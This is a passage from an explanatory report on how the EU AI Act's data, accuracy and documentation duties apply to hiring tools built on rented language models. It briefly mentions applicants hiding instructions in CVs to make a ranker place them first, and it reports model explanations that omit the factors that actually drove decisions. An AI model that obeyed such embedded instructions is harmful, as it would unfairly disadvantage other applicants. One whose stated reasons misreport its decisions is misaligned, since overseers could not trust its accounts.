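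Paragraph 2 is wider than the old rule. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may now use sensitive data for the same purpose and under the same conditions. Paragraph 2 does not oblige them to look for bias. The company that made Firm B's model could therefore use such data to check it for bias.

According to a summary by the Council of the EU, the Commission wanted to make it easier to comply with data protection law. Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the processing of sensitive data to check for bias to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text of the Omnibus keeps the words "strictly necessary". The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still counts sensitive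 data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards.

Article 4a helps a provider that can only test the model. Article 10(6) expressly applies paragraph 1 to testing data, so Firm B could ask applicants about their ethnic origin and compare shortlisting rates among people with similar experience. The conditions make this awkward, because name-swapped CVs are largely synthetic and Firm B would first have to show that they cannot answer its question. It could show this for vocational qualifications.

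The ban on access by other parties is harder to satisfy, because Firm B sends its CVs to the model company's servers. The firm could keep applicants' answers about their origin to itself and match them with the rankings afterwards. But a CV that mentions volunteering at a mosque may already reveal sensitive information, so Firm B might have to remove such details or run a model on its own machines. It would also have to delete the data after correcting the bias, then collect more if a later model version needed the same check. Permission to use the data also won't help much if applicants don't want to provide it.

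### What the draft standards cover

Two draft European standards, one on data sets and one on bias, are meant to explain how to carry out these duties. Neither was finished by October 2026. The draft on data sets, prEN 18284 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and completeness, according to a notice on the standards website StandICT.

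*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlined both drafts as they stood in June 2025. Davenport convenes a working group in the committee responsible for them. The data set draft covered data from planning and collection through labelling to retirement, including how to keep test data independent. The bias draft covered how to assess bias in data sets and reduce it in raw data and labels. Most of this suits Firm A. A section on reducing the *impact* of biased data could be more useful to Firm B, if it allows for corrections made after training.

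Davenport was still asking for help with measures of bias. The committee had also left out the rule on sensitive data, partly because it is a permission rather than a requirement, and partly because the committee did not know how to standardise phrases like "strictly necessary".

### Can output tests satisfy a duty about data?

Article 10(6) is the best support for answering yes. Lawmakers expected some systems to have only testing data and still applied points (f) to (h) to them. Examining test CVs cannot uncover the origin of a bias that came from somewhere else, so the purpose of the examination must be to make sure the test can detect that bias, as Punzi and colleagues assume in their checklist. Output tests also directly measure the effect on people, which is the concern of paragraph 2(f). Because the direction of bias changed between model generations, these tests are probably better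 evidence of discrimination than anything Firm B could learn from reading the corpus.

The wording of paragraph 2 suggests that output tests are not enough. It requires providers to examine data sets, and a shortlist is not a training, validation or testing data set. Articles 9 and 15 already deal with how a system behaves, so if output tests were enough, paragraph 2(f) would add very little. Output tests also cover only the conditions that someone thought to try, and the provider has an interest in trying easy ones. A company that used Karvonen and Marks's bare prompt would have passed models that produced double-digit gaps with a realistic one. Reading the data can alert a provider to a problem it had not thought of, such as how recruiters treated career breaks.

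For Firm A, the wording should prevail. Firm A has the records and the duty plainly covers them, so it would have to examine them even if a name-swap test showed no gap. For Firm B, output tests can be enough only if the corpus is outside Article 10. In that case, Firm B has to check that its test CVs include enough older applicants and enough vocational qualifications, and that their labels are sound. The name-swapped CVs are also testing data, so the same duty requires Firm B to choose them carefully.

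Even then, a provider could examine 500 test CVs, find them well balanced, and arguably comply with points (f) and (g) without checking whether its ranker ranks CVs with German names higher. An obligation to run that check would have to come from Article 9's general duty to manage risks.

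## What accuracy means when the output is open-ended

Besides managing risks, a provider has to show that its system does its job well enough. Article 15 applies this requirement to the finished system, so Firm B's ranker must meet it even if Firm B knows little about the pre-training corpus. Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, which Firm B's own recruiters will read.

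Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, is more specific. The provider must state the system's expected overall accuracy for its intended purpose, and its accuracy for the particular people or groups on whom it will be used. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system. Neither text sets a minimum accuracy or explains how to recognise a correct output.

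In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act uses the word more broadly. In its request for technical standards, the Commission described accuracy as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. The broader meaning suits Firm B, because a shortlist can be good or bad even if no single shortlist is correct, but it leaves the firm with no obvious quantity to measure.

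### Four choices behind Firm A's 90%

Firm A can count its errors. Its 3,000 test results fit in a table that engineers call a confusion matrix.

| | Recruiters had invited | Recruiters had rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier recommends inviting** | 400 | 100 |
| **Classifier recommends rejecting** | 200 | 2,300 |

Even here, the provider makes choices that determine whether a system looks accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold for acceptance. Their example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. One such app was advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never detected it could score about as well.

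Firm A's choice of metric matters for the same reason. Its classifier is 90% accurate, but accuracy gives an unwanted invitation and a missed candidate the same weight. Precision is the share of applicants the classifier recommended whom recruiters had also invited, or 400 out of 500 (80%). Recall is the share of invited applicants that the classifier found, or 400 out of 600 (67%). The program that rejects everybody has an accuracy of 80% but a recall of zero.

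To balance the metrics, Firm A has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose it lowers the cut-off score, so that the classifier recommends 800 people and finds 500 of the 600. Missed candidates fall from 200 to 100, unwanted invitations rise from 100 to 300, and accuracy drops to 87%. If a missed candidate counts $u$ times as much as an unwanted invitation, the total cost of errors is

$$100 + 200u \quad\text{at the old cut-off, and}\quad 300 + 100u \quad\text{at the new one.}$$

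The two are equal when $u = 2$. If Firm A thinks overlooking a good applicant is more than twice as bad as wasting an interview, it should prefer the setting with the lower accuracy. The F1 score, a common way of combining precision and recall, is 0.73 at the old cut-off and 0.71 at the new one, so a firm choosing by F1 would pick the old cut-off without anyone discussing $u$. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that combined scores hide such judgements from an auditor, and see advantages in reporting each metric separately.

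Measurement means choosing test cases that resemble the people on whom the system will be used, and estimating how much chance affects the result. Some of the decisions look trivial, such as whether a hospital should keep all its photographs of one patient together in either the training data or the test data. Keeping them together may be better, since the aim is to learn how well the software works on new patients. Firm A should consider doing the same with people who have applied twice.

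Setting the threshold is the most openly moral choice, because it means deciding how much harm is tolerable. A melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than dermatologists, but a lower standard may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a family doctor. By the same reasoning, a CV classifier needs higher recall if nobody reads the CVs it rejects than if it only decides which ones a recruiter reads first.

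The Act leaves these choices to Firm A, but the firm can make each one, write down its reasons and redo the calculation if an inspector disagrees. Article 15 therefore works for Firm A much as lawmakers intended.

### What Firm B can score

Suppose Firm B tests its ranker on an old batch of 50 applications, from which its recruiters picked ten people. The ranker returns ten names in order, each with a written reason, and seven of them are people the recruiters picked. The simplest way to score the list is to treat it as ten invitations and 40 rejections. The ranker then agrees with the recruiters about the seven people they both chose and the 37 they both left out, so its accuracy is 44 out of 50, or 88%. Its precision and recall are both 70%. A random list of ten would include two of the recruiters' picks on average, which gives an accuracy of 68%.

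All these figures ignore the order of the names. If a recruiter ranks the same ten people, Firm B can compare the two rankings pair by pair. Ten people make 45 pairs. If the ranker and the recruiter agree on who is better in 36 pairs and disagree in nine, a common measure called Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{36 - 9}{45} = 0.6$$

on a scale from −1 to 1. The measure treats every pair alike, though. If Firm B interviews only the top five, a swap between fifth and sixth place costs someone an interview, while a swap between ninth and tenth changes nothing.

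Some parts of the output have right answers. A program can check that the list contains ten different people, that all of them applied, and that everyone shortlisted for a driving job has a licence. An employee can compare a reason such as "six years managing shops" with the CV. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted screening into stages, beginning with parsing, which extracts details such as qualifications from a CV. Firm B could ask the model for those details separately and score them as strictly as Firm A scores its classifier. But a model that extracts every detail correctly can still rank the wrong people highest.

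A reason the model gives can also be true without having influenced the ranking. Karvonen and Marks found that a model's explanations never mentioned the race or gender that had changed its decisions, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite other research in which a model's stated reasoning did not necessarily match what shaped its behaviour. Firm B can therefore report how often the reasons are factually correct, but it should not present that figure as evidence that the rankings are sound.

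#### Agreement with human raters

For the ranking itself, the natural comparison is with people. Firm B could ask two recruiters to go through 400 old applications independently and mark those they would shortlist. Suppose each marks 20%, and they agree on 84% of the applications. Much of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each picked 20% at random would agree on $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 68\%$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

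$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

The recruiters' agreement with each other is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which limits what Firm B can learn about its ranker. If the ranker agrees with one of the recruiters on 83% of the applications, the disagreements on the other 17% may be mistakes by the ranker, mistakes by the recruiter or cases where sensible people differ.

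Firm B can get a firmer standard by having a panel discuss the disputed cases against written criteria. This takes staff time, and it does not help if everyone on the panel undervalues the same kind of applicant. Firm A has the same problem, because its labels are recruiters' decisions. But Firm A gets its labels from ordinary hiring, while Firm B has to create some of its own, especially for the written reasons, which recruiters did not write in the past.

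Firm B could measure accuracy against how well people later did in the job, instead of relying on recruiters' opinions. But it has that data only for the people it hired, so it could never discover that a rejected applicant would have been excellent.

#### Grading by another model

Another language model can grade thousands of outputs in an afternoon, which makes it tempting to use one in place of the recruiters. The grader makes errors of its own, however, and they do not cancel out. Suppose it accepts 95% of the written reasons that people consider acceptable, but also 40% of those they consider unacceptable, perhaps because the bad ones are fluently written. If 80% of the ranker's reasons are in fact acceptable, the grader will accept

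$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 84\%$$

of them. Firm B can work backwards from this. If $q$ is the share the grader accepts, $s$ its acceptance rate for good reasons and $f$ its acceptance rate for bad ones, the true share is

$$\frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.84 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} = 80\%.$$

To do so, it needs to know $s$ and $f$ for its own applications, which it can only learn by having people check a sample. A grading model reduces the human work but does not remove it.

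The correction also fails if the people who check the sample tend to miss the same errors as the grader. A grader built on the same model as the ranker, or trained on similar text, may undervalue vocational qualifications as the ranker does, and so approve the ranker's worst decisions. If the grader compares two shortlists, Firm B should show it each pair in both orders. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models gave a small advantage to whichever candidate came first, and a grader may do the same with shortlists.

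### How much 400 test cases can show

Suppose Firm B settles on one metric, agreement with a panel on whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist, and the ranker scores 90% on 400 old applications. If the cases are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

or three percentage points either way. For the overall figure, that is tolerable.

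Annex IV also requires figures for specific groups. If 40 of the 400 applicants are over 55 and the ranker is right about 36 of them, its score is again 90%, but the margin is now about nine points. The simple formula is rough with so few cases, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 77% to 96%. Firm B could not tell whether the ranker does as well for older applicants as for others or considerably worse. To get the margin down to three points, it would need about 400 applicants over 55, so it would have to collect some 4,000 applications at random or deliberately seek out older applicants' CVs.

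Combinations of characteristics make this harder. Two sexes, three age bands and four regions of origin make 24 groups, so a test set of 400 has an average of 17 people per group. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error for 17 people is about 14 points. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that developers often compromise by matching the test set to the population on each characteristic separately, which can leave the combinations badly represented. The figures for women and for applicants over 55 could both look fine even if the ranker regularly overlooked women over 55.

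These calculations flatter Firm B in one respect. The ranker handles 50 applications at a time, and if one weak applicant gets onto the list, somebody else has to drop off. The 400 cases are really eight batches. If results within a batch have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.05} \approx 1.86$$

from three points to about five and a half.

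#### Choosing the best of 20 prompts

A template's score on the applications that Firm B used to choose it is probably too high, and a calculation can show by how much. Suppose an employee writes 20 templates, all of which have a true accuracy of 90%, and tries each on the same 400 applications. Chance will make some look better than others. With a standard error of 1.5 points, and assuming the templates' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score

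$$90 + 1.87 \times 1.5 \approx 92.8\%$$

where 1.87 is the expected value of the largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. Firm B would then declare an accuracy nearly three points too high without having improved anything.

Templates that steer the same model tend to fail on the same CVs, which reduces the gain from chance. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, that gain is about two points. But a program that writes prompts automatically may try 500 of them, and the gain would then exceed four points if their scores were independent. Firm B therefore needs a single score on fresh applications, like Firm A's score on its test set. It can easily forget this step because editing a paragraph of English does not feel like training.

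### Changes of wording and repeated runs

A test result also applies only to the prompt wording used in the test. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with every version of the prompt. Some versions asked politely and others gave an order. Politeness sometimes helped a good deal on individual questions and sometimes hurt, but the differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. The scores also depended heavily on whether passing a question required a correct answer in most of the 100 attempts or in all of them.

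Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. The pattern still matters for hiring, because an average can stay steady while results for individuals change. Two templates could each agree with the panel on 90% of applications and reject different people. Wording can also change how groups fare, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added a company's details to a bare prompt.

Even with the prompt fixed, sampling makes the output vary, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers, the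 most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. He traced the differences to how servers process requests together. The number of requests changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers, which changes tiny rounding errors. These occasionally change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks. After he rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers matched. Firm B could do the same if it ran an open model on its own machines, but a customer who rents a model can't control the server software.

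Most such differences are as harmless as the two birthplaces. For a ranker, they matter when applicants are close together. Suppose Firm B runs one batch of 50 ten times. Seven people make the list every time, and the other three places go to different members of a group of six. The ranker may agree with the panel equally often in every run, so its accuracy looks stable even though chance partly decides which of those six make the list. Firm B could rank each batch several times and average the results, which costs more but makes the list steadier. It should also report how many applicants' results change between runs, since neither an accuracy figure nor its margin of error shows this.

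It is doubtful whether Article 15 requires that. The Act does not define consistency, and Gardhouse and colleagues write that people usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. By that measure, Firm B's ranker would be consistent. A more natural reading of "perform consistently" would also cover whether the same applicant gets the same result. The choice of reading makes no difference for Firm A, because its classifier always gives the same CV the same score.

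### Why the model company's benchmark scores are not enough

Model companies publish scores on dozens of public tests, and customers rely on them. Punzi and colleagues mention benchmark studies among the reasons companies choose closed commercial models over open ones. But these scores don't measure what Firm B has to report in the accuracy section of its documentation. The model company tested the model alone, on other tasks, with its own prompts. Firm B has to document a system with a particular template and particular documents, used on people applying for jobs in Germany. A high score in mathematics or coding may be a reason to try the model, but it gives Firm B no error rate for shortlists.

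Benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined an ability, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers.

Test questions can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces memorised answers instead of working them out. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults in public software. The researchers gave leading models the description of a fault, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76%, but no model did better than 53% on software projects outside the benchmark. The gap suggests memorisation, although some of it may arise because the benchmark uses well-known projects whose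 files are easier to guess.

Firm B's old applications are better protected, since they were never on the public web. But testing the ranker means sending them to the model company's servers. If the contract lets the company train on customers' data, a later version of the model may already have been trained on the test, including the panel's answers if Firm B put those in a prompt for a grading model.

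Benchmarks made for a specific use would be more helpful, and Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage them. In early 2026, however, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing them or what form they would take.

Firm B can test accuracy without seeing inside the model. Article 15 regulates the whole system, which Firm B can test with the template, documents and settings its recruiters use. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, sort checks on AI systems by whether they examine the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. Checks on the final product examine its behaviour, which Firm B can observe as well as anyone. In this respect Article 15 suits a rented model much better than Article 10 does.

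The only method Buscemi and colleagues list under accuracy and uncertainty is calibration, a check on the model that compares its stated confidence with how often it is right. Firm A can do this easily because its classifier gives each applicant a probability. Recruiters should have invited about 80% of the applicants given a probability of 0.8. Firm B's ranker produces an ordered list without probabilities. Firm B could ask it for a confidence figure beside each name, but that figure would also be generated text, and the firm would have to test whether it was reliable.

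Like the name-swap test, though, a whole-system test covers only the conditions someone thought to include, and this limits Firm B more than Firm A. Firm A's classifier accepts a fixed list of numbers, so its engineer can list the possible inputs. Firm B's ranker accepts any text, so an applicant might submit a CV in an unusual format or hide an instruction in it telling the model to rank them first. A 90% score on ordinary CVs wouldn't show how the ranker handles either case.

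### When is a ranker accurate enough?

Firm B still has to decide whether 90% is appropriate. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, proposes comparing a system with whatever commonly does the same job. The minimum would be the average accuracy of humans or of a conventional technical system, whichever is higher. Other AI systems would count as the state of the art only once their accuracy has been normal for a reasonable time, so that one exceptional product does not put every competitor in breach. A system below the minimum could still be lawful if its provider proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

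Firm B could apply this test fairly cheaply. It would have ordinary recruiters shortlist the same 400 applications, then compare their decisions and the ranker's with the panel's. If the recruiters match the panel on 86% of the applications and the ranker matches it on 90%, the ranker passes. If the ranker matches it on 84%, the gap could be due to chance, and Firm B would need a larger test or a rule for whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the ranker.

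There is a case for requiring an AI system to be more accurate than people. Different recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one undervalues may do better with another. A single ranker with a systematic error repeats it in every batch, and if many employers use the same model, the applicant may face that error at each of them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that people may find it harder to contest an AI system's decision, which is another reason to require higher accuracy.

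When a task has no accepted metric, Schnurr suggests that the system should be accurate enough not to cause risks to its intended users. This standard fits Firm B's written reasons, which nobody can score as simply right or wrong. But the users of a hiring tool are recruiters, while the people most at risk are applicants. To protect the right people, the standard would have to cover everyone affected by the output. It would also turn a question about accuracy into one about risk, which Article 9 already covers.

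### Agents

The difficulties grow when a system acts instead of producing a list. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000. A buyer would learn very little from a single accuracy figure that averaged such uneven performance.

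In their view, accuracy requires a standard for judging an output right or wrong, and many agents' tasks have none. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Measuring consistency does not help, since it usually means checking that the accuracy figure stays steady, and that figure was uninformative to begin with. Their argument is strongest when the agent must choose between several deserving families. But giving a flat to someone who does not qualify is still an error that an auditor can count, just as Firm B can count shortlisted drivers without a licence.

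Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's concepts because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and doesn't require a set of correct answers. But they find the Act's version narrow, since it centres on technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. For systems that keep learning, it deals mainly with biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. An agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted does not have a technical fault in this sense.

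If the provider of the interview-booking agent that rejected 32 of 40 applicants measured the share of interview slots filled without a clash, the agent would score 100%. If the provider had installed a backup, the agent would also keep working when the calendar software failed. The provider could then declare excellent accuracy and robustness for scheduling, even though no metric covered the decision that mattered to the applicants, which was whether to reject them.

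Better measures of reliability are possible. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues separate it into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A provider that reported only the share of tasks completed would not show how little reliability had improved.

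### The missing standard on accuracy

A harmonised standard was supposed to explain how to do all this. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked for separate specifications on accuracy and robustness by 31 August 2025. The standards bodies initially combined them in one draft, prEN 18229-2. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a working group had finished its version by February 2026 and was about to send it to the Commission before opening it to public comment.

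The plan had changed by July, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and listed no part on accuracy. In the German register, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency. A company that ordered this draft because of its title would get guidance on a different article of the Act.

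Accuracy is now covered by a new Part 4, prEN 18229-4, and robustness by Part 5. DIN records both projects as having begun on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft for either. For Part 2, DIN lists a project start in September 2025 and a German edition of the draft dated January 2027, 16 months later. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would appear in December 2027, when the duties for hiring tools begin to apply. The committee may be quicker if it can reuse text it has already written. But the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it first.

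The finished standard may not settle much for Firm B, and it probably won't specify how many good applicants a ranker may overlook. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notice describes Part 4 as covering terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy that are not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier draft to help companies with procedure, such as how to select and document metrics, but to leave the hard judgements to them.

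International standards in development may help more with open-ended output. ETUC describes one of them, ISO/IEC 23282, as covering numerical metrics and other ways of evaluating systems that process human language, with guidance on choosing between them and interpreting the results. Portail Qualité also lists projects on measuring recommendation systems and on the quality of generative AI's output. Firm B could use these to defend its choice of metrics, but following them would not give it the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

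## Technical documentation when the model belongs to someone else

Firm B's accuracy figures go into its technical documentation, the file that Article 11 requires a provider to complete before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use. The file must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and give the authorities enough information to check. The provider must keep it up to date and, under Article 18, available to the authorities for ten years. Firm A can write its file entirely from its own records. Firm B can describe its template, its tests and its document store, but the company that supplied the ranking model may not want to explain how the model was made.

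### What Annex IV expects a provider to know

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the file. Its second point, on how the system was developed, is the hardest for Firm B.

- Design choices: the general logic of the algorithms, the main choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", and what the system is designed to optimise for. Firm A would write that its classifier minimises the error in predicting recruiters' decisions, and that it assumes those decisions were mostly sound.
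- Training methods and data: datasheets on how the developer trained the system, where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. Firm A would describe its 14,000 training applications and explain that each label records a recruiter's decision.
- Testing: the procedures, the test data, the metrics, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
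- Computing resources: what the developer used to build, train and test the system.

Firm B can complete the entry on testing, since it tests the whole ranker itself. It can only partly complete the entry on what the system is designed to optimise for. The firm's template instructs the model to find the ten best applicants, but the model company trained the model first to predict text and then to produce answers that scored well by criteria Firm B has not seen.

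Annex IV does, however, cover providers that build on other companies' work. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, the description of the development process must include any "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. The 2021 proposal contained almost the same words, so its drafters already expected some providers to use trained components from elsewhere. Firm B can fully complete this entry by naming the model and version, stating that it changed no parameters, and describing the template and the search step it added. But the entry covers only what Firm B did with the model, not how the model company made it.

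Annex IV is also flexible. It requires information only as applicable to the system in question, and datasheets on training only where relevant. Firm B could argue that they are not relevant to a provider that trained nothing. The strength of this argument depends on whether the data duties in Article 10 cover the pre-training corpus. If they do, an empty datasheet is a serious omission; otherwise, Firm B has no compliance to demonstrate for the corpus. Paul and Nandy take a middle position, in which the file needs only a general description of the training data.

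Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises. If Firm B qualifies, it will have less to write, but the form must still cover the elements of Annex IV, so Firm B will have to obtain any facts it lacks.

### What the model company has to supply

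Under Article 53(1)(b), the model company must give documentation to providers that intend to build its model into their systems. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the company's acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed for integration. Most of this helps an engineer connect the model to other software. The only item about how the model was made covers the data used for training, testing and validation, including "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies".

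The model company must also write a fuller file for the authorities, as described in Annex XI. It covers training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the company obtained and selected its data, and how it looked for biases. These items closely match the parts of Annex IV that Firm B cannot complete. The model company must therefore already have written down much of what Firm B needs, but it has to provide the file only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request, and not to its customers.

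If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The authority might then know more than Firm B about why the ranker behaves as it does.

Firm B can also read the public summary of the training data. The Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers the main public data sets, licensed and user data, and the internet domains from which the company collected the most text. If a large job site is on the list, Firm B can infer that the corpus probably includes job adverts. It cannot tell how many CVs the corpus contains, or whether they resemble those of its own applicants.

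The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from the same month, includes a model documentation form that combines the contents of Annexes XI and XII. The form shows who should receive each entry. Downstream providers get the entries on the type, origin and curation of the data, but only the authorities get those on how the company selected data and looked for biases. Signatories also commit to answering downstream providers' requests for further information needed to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. This commitment may help Firm B more than the form does, if its supplier has signed the code. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025.

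Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point for deciding what to ask a supplier. He adds that high-risk duties may require more, because the form applies to every general-purpose model, whatever its use. The gaps for Firm B are listed below.

| Required by Annex IV | What Firm B can write itself | What Annex XII adds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of third-party models | Model version, template, search step | How to integrate the model | None |
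| Design choices and reasons | Why it chose this model and template | Intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters | Why the model company trained the model as it did |
| Training methods | Nothing, unless it fine-tunes | Nothing specific | Methods and goals of each stage of training |
| Data provenance | Origin of the CVs used to choose and test the template | Type and origin of the data | Amount of German text; whether the data includes CVs |
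| Labelling | How recruiters or a panel judged the test CVs | Nothing specific | Who rated the model's answers, and by what criteria |
| Cleaning | How it prepared its own CVs | Curation methods | What the filters removed |
| Testing | Results for the whole ranker, with signed reports | Information on the model company's test data | The model company's results on similar tasks |
| Computing resources | Resources used for its own tests | Nothing specific | Computation used to train the model |
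| Cybersecurity | Access controls, checks for instructions hidden in CVs | Nothing specific | Known weaknesses of the model |

The lack of information about labelling may matter a great deal to applicants, who are hardly affected by the lack of information about computing resources. After pre-training, model companies commonly train their models on people's ratings of possible answers, and those ratings could affect which applicants a model prefers. Gao and colleagues suspected that this later training caused the change in the direction of racial bias in their hiring audit. Annex XII does not specifically require the model company to disclose who rated the answers or what instructions they followed.

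### The duty to cooperate and the written agreement

Article 25 contains two duties that could fill these gaps. Which one applies depends on what Firm B started from.

Article 25(2) applies if Firm B turned a vendor's chat assistant into a hiring tool and so became the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with Firm B. The Digital Omnibus added that this cooperation includes, where relevant, making available technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, informing Firm B of "known limitations and failure modes", and giving it "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". For example, the vendor might tell Firm B that the assistant often misreads two-column CVs and give it an account for testing a fixed version.

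Article 25(4) applies when Firm B builds its own system around a rented model. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. This aim is broad, but the paragraph contains no list like the new one in Article 25(2).

Some vendors' compliance guides mistakenly cite Article 25(3) for the written agreement. That provision determines when the manufacturer of a product such as a medical device counts as the provider of an AI system that serves as its safety component, and it does not cover information sharing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, confirms this.

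The Omnibus both extended these duties and attached fines to them. Parliament had adopted a first set of amendments in March 2026, but according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text Parliament approved in June replaced them. The final version on EUR-Lex makes three changes that matter to Firm B:

- Article 25(2) has the list of documentation, known limitations and technical access.
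- Article 25(4) now names suppliers of an "AI model". Before, it listed systems, tools, services, components and processes, and one had to treat a model as a component.
- Article 99(4) has a new point (da), which extends the fines for breaching other high-risk duties to Article 25(2) and (4).

The second change would also apply to Firm A in the earlier example, which sells its trained classifier to a staffing agency and may escape both the high-risk rules and Chapter V. The term "AI model" is not limited to general-purpose models, so Firm A would have to agree in writing to supply the information the agency needs.

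It is less clear that anyone could fine Firm A for refusing. Point (da) covers the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models, so point (da) covers the company behind Firm B's model. The definition does not include companies that supply only a single-purpose model or only sell job descriptions for a retrieval store. These suppliers must make the agreement but may be outside the new penalty.

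Firm B, however, is clearly a provider. Article 25(4) places the duty on both parties and contains no rule for when one of them refuses, so Firm B could in theory be fined for lacking an agreement that a much larger company would not sign. An authority would probably take Firm B's efforts into account. Even so, a small employer that accepts a model company's standard terms online has little power to negotiate. The AI Office may publish template contract terms to help, but they would be voluntary. The Omnibus also left the list of suppliers in Article 25(4) unchanged, so the list still does not mention models.

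Timing is another problem. Article 53 already applies, but Article 25 does not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Firm B needs a finished file by that day, so it must ask for most of the information before Article 25 requires the supplier to provide it.

### Schnurr's proposals for sharing information

The Act does not specify what an agreement under Article 25(4) should contain. Schnurr, in a paper published shortly before the Omnibus became law, suggests starting from the provider's duties and identifying what a supplier could contribute to each. For risk management, the supplier could describe the risks it has identified, its measures against them and the scope of its tests. For data governance, it could describe the general content of the data, quality checks, known gaps and any results of bias assessments, separately for training, validation and testing data. For accuracy,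 it could report average performance, how much performance varies between uses, and what could make performance worse.

He does not make a similar list for technical documentation under Article 11 or instructions under Article 13, but he recommends that someone do so. His lists still match much of the table above. A supplier that followed them would tell Firm B about its bias assessments, which Annex XII does not specifically require.

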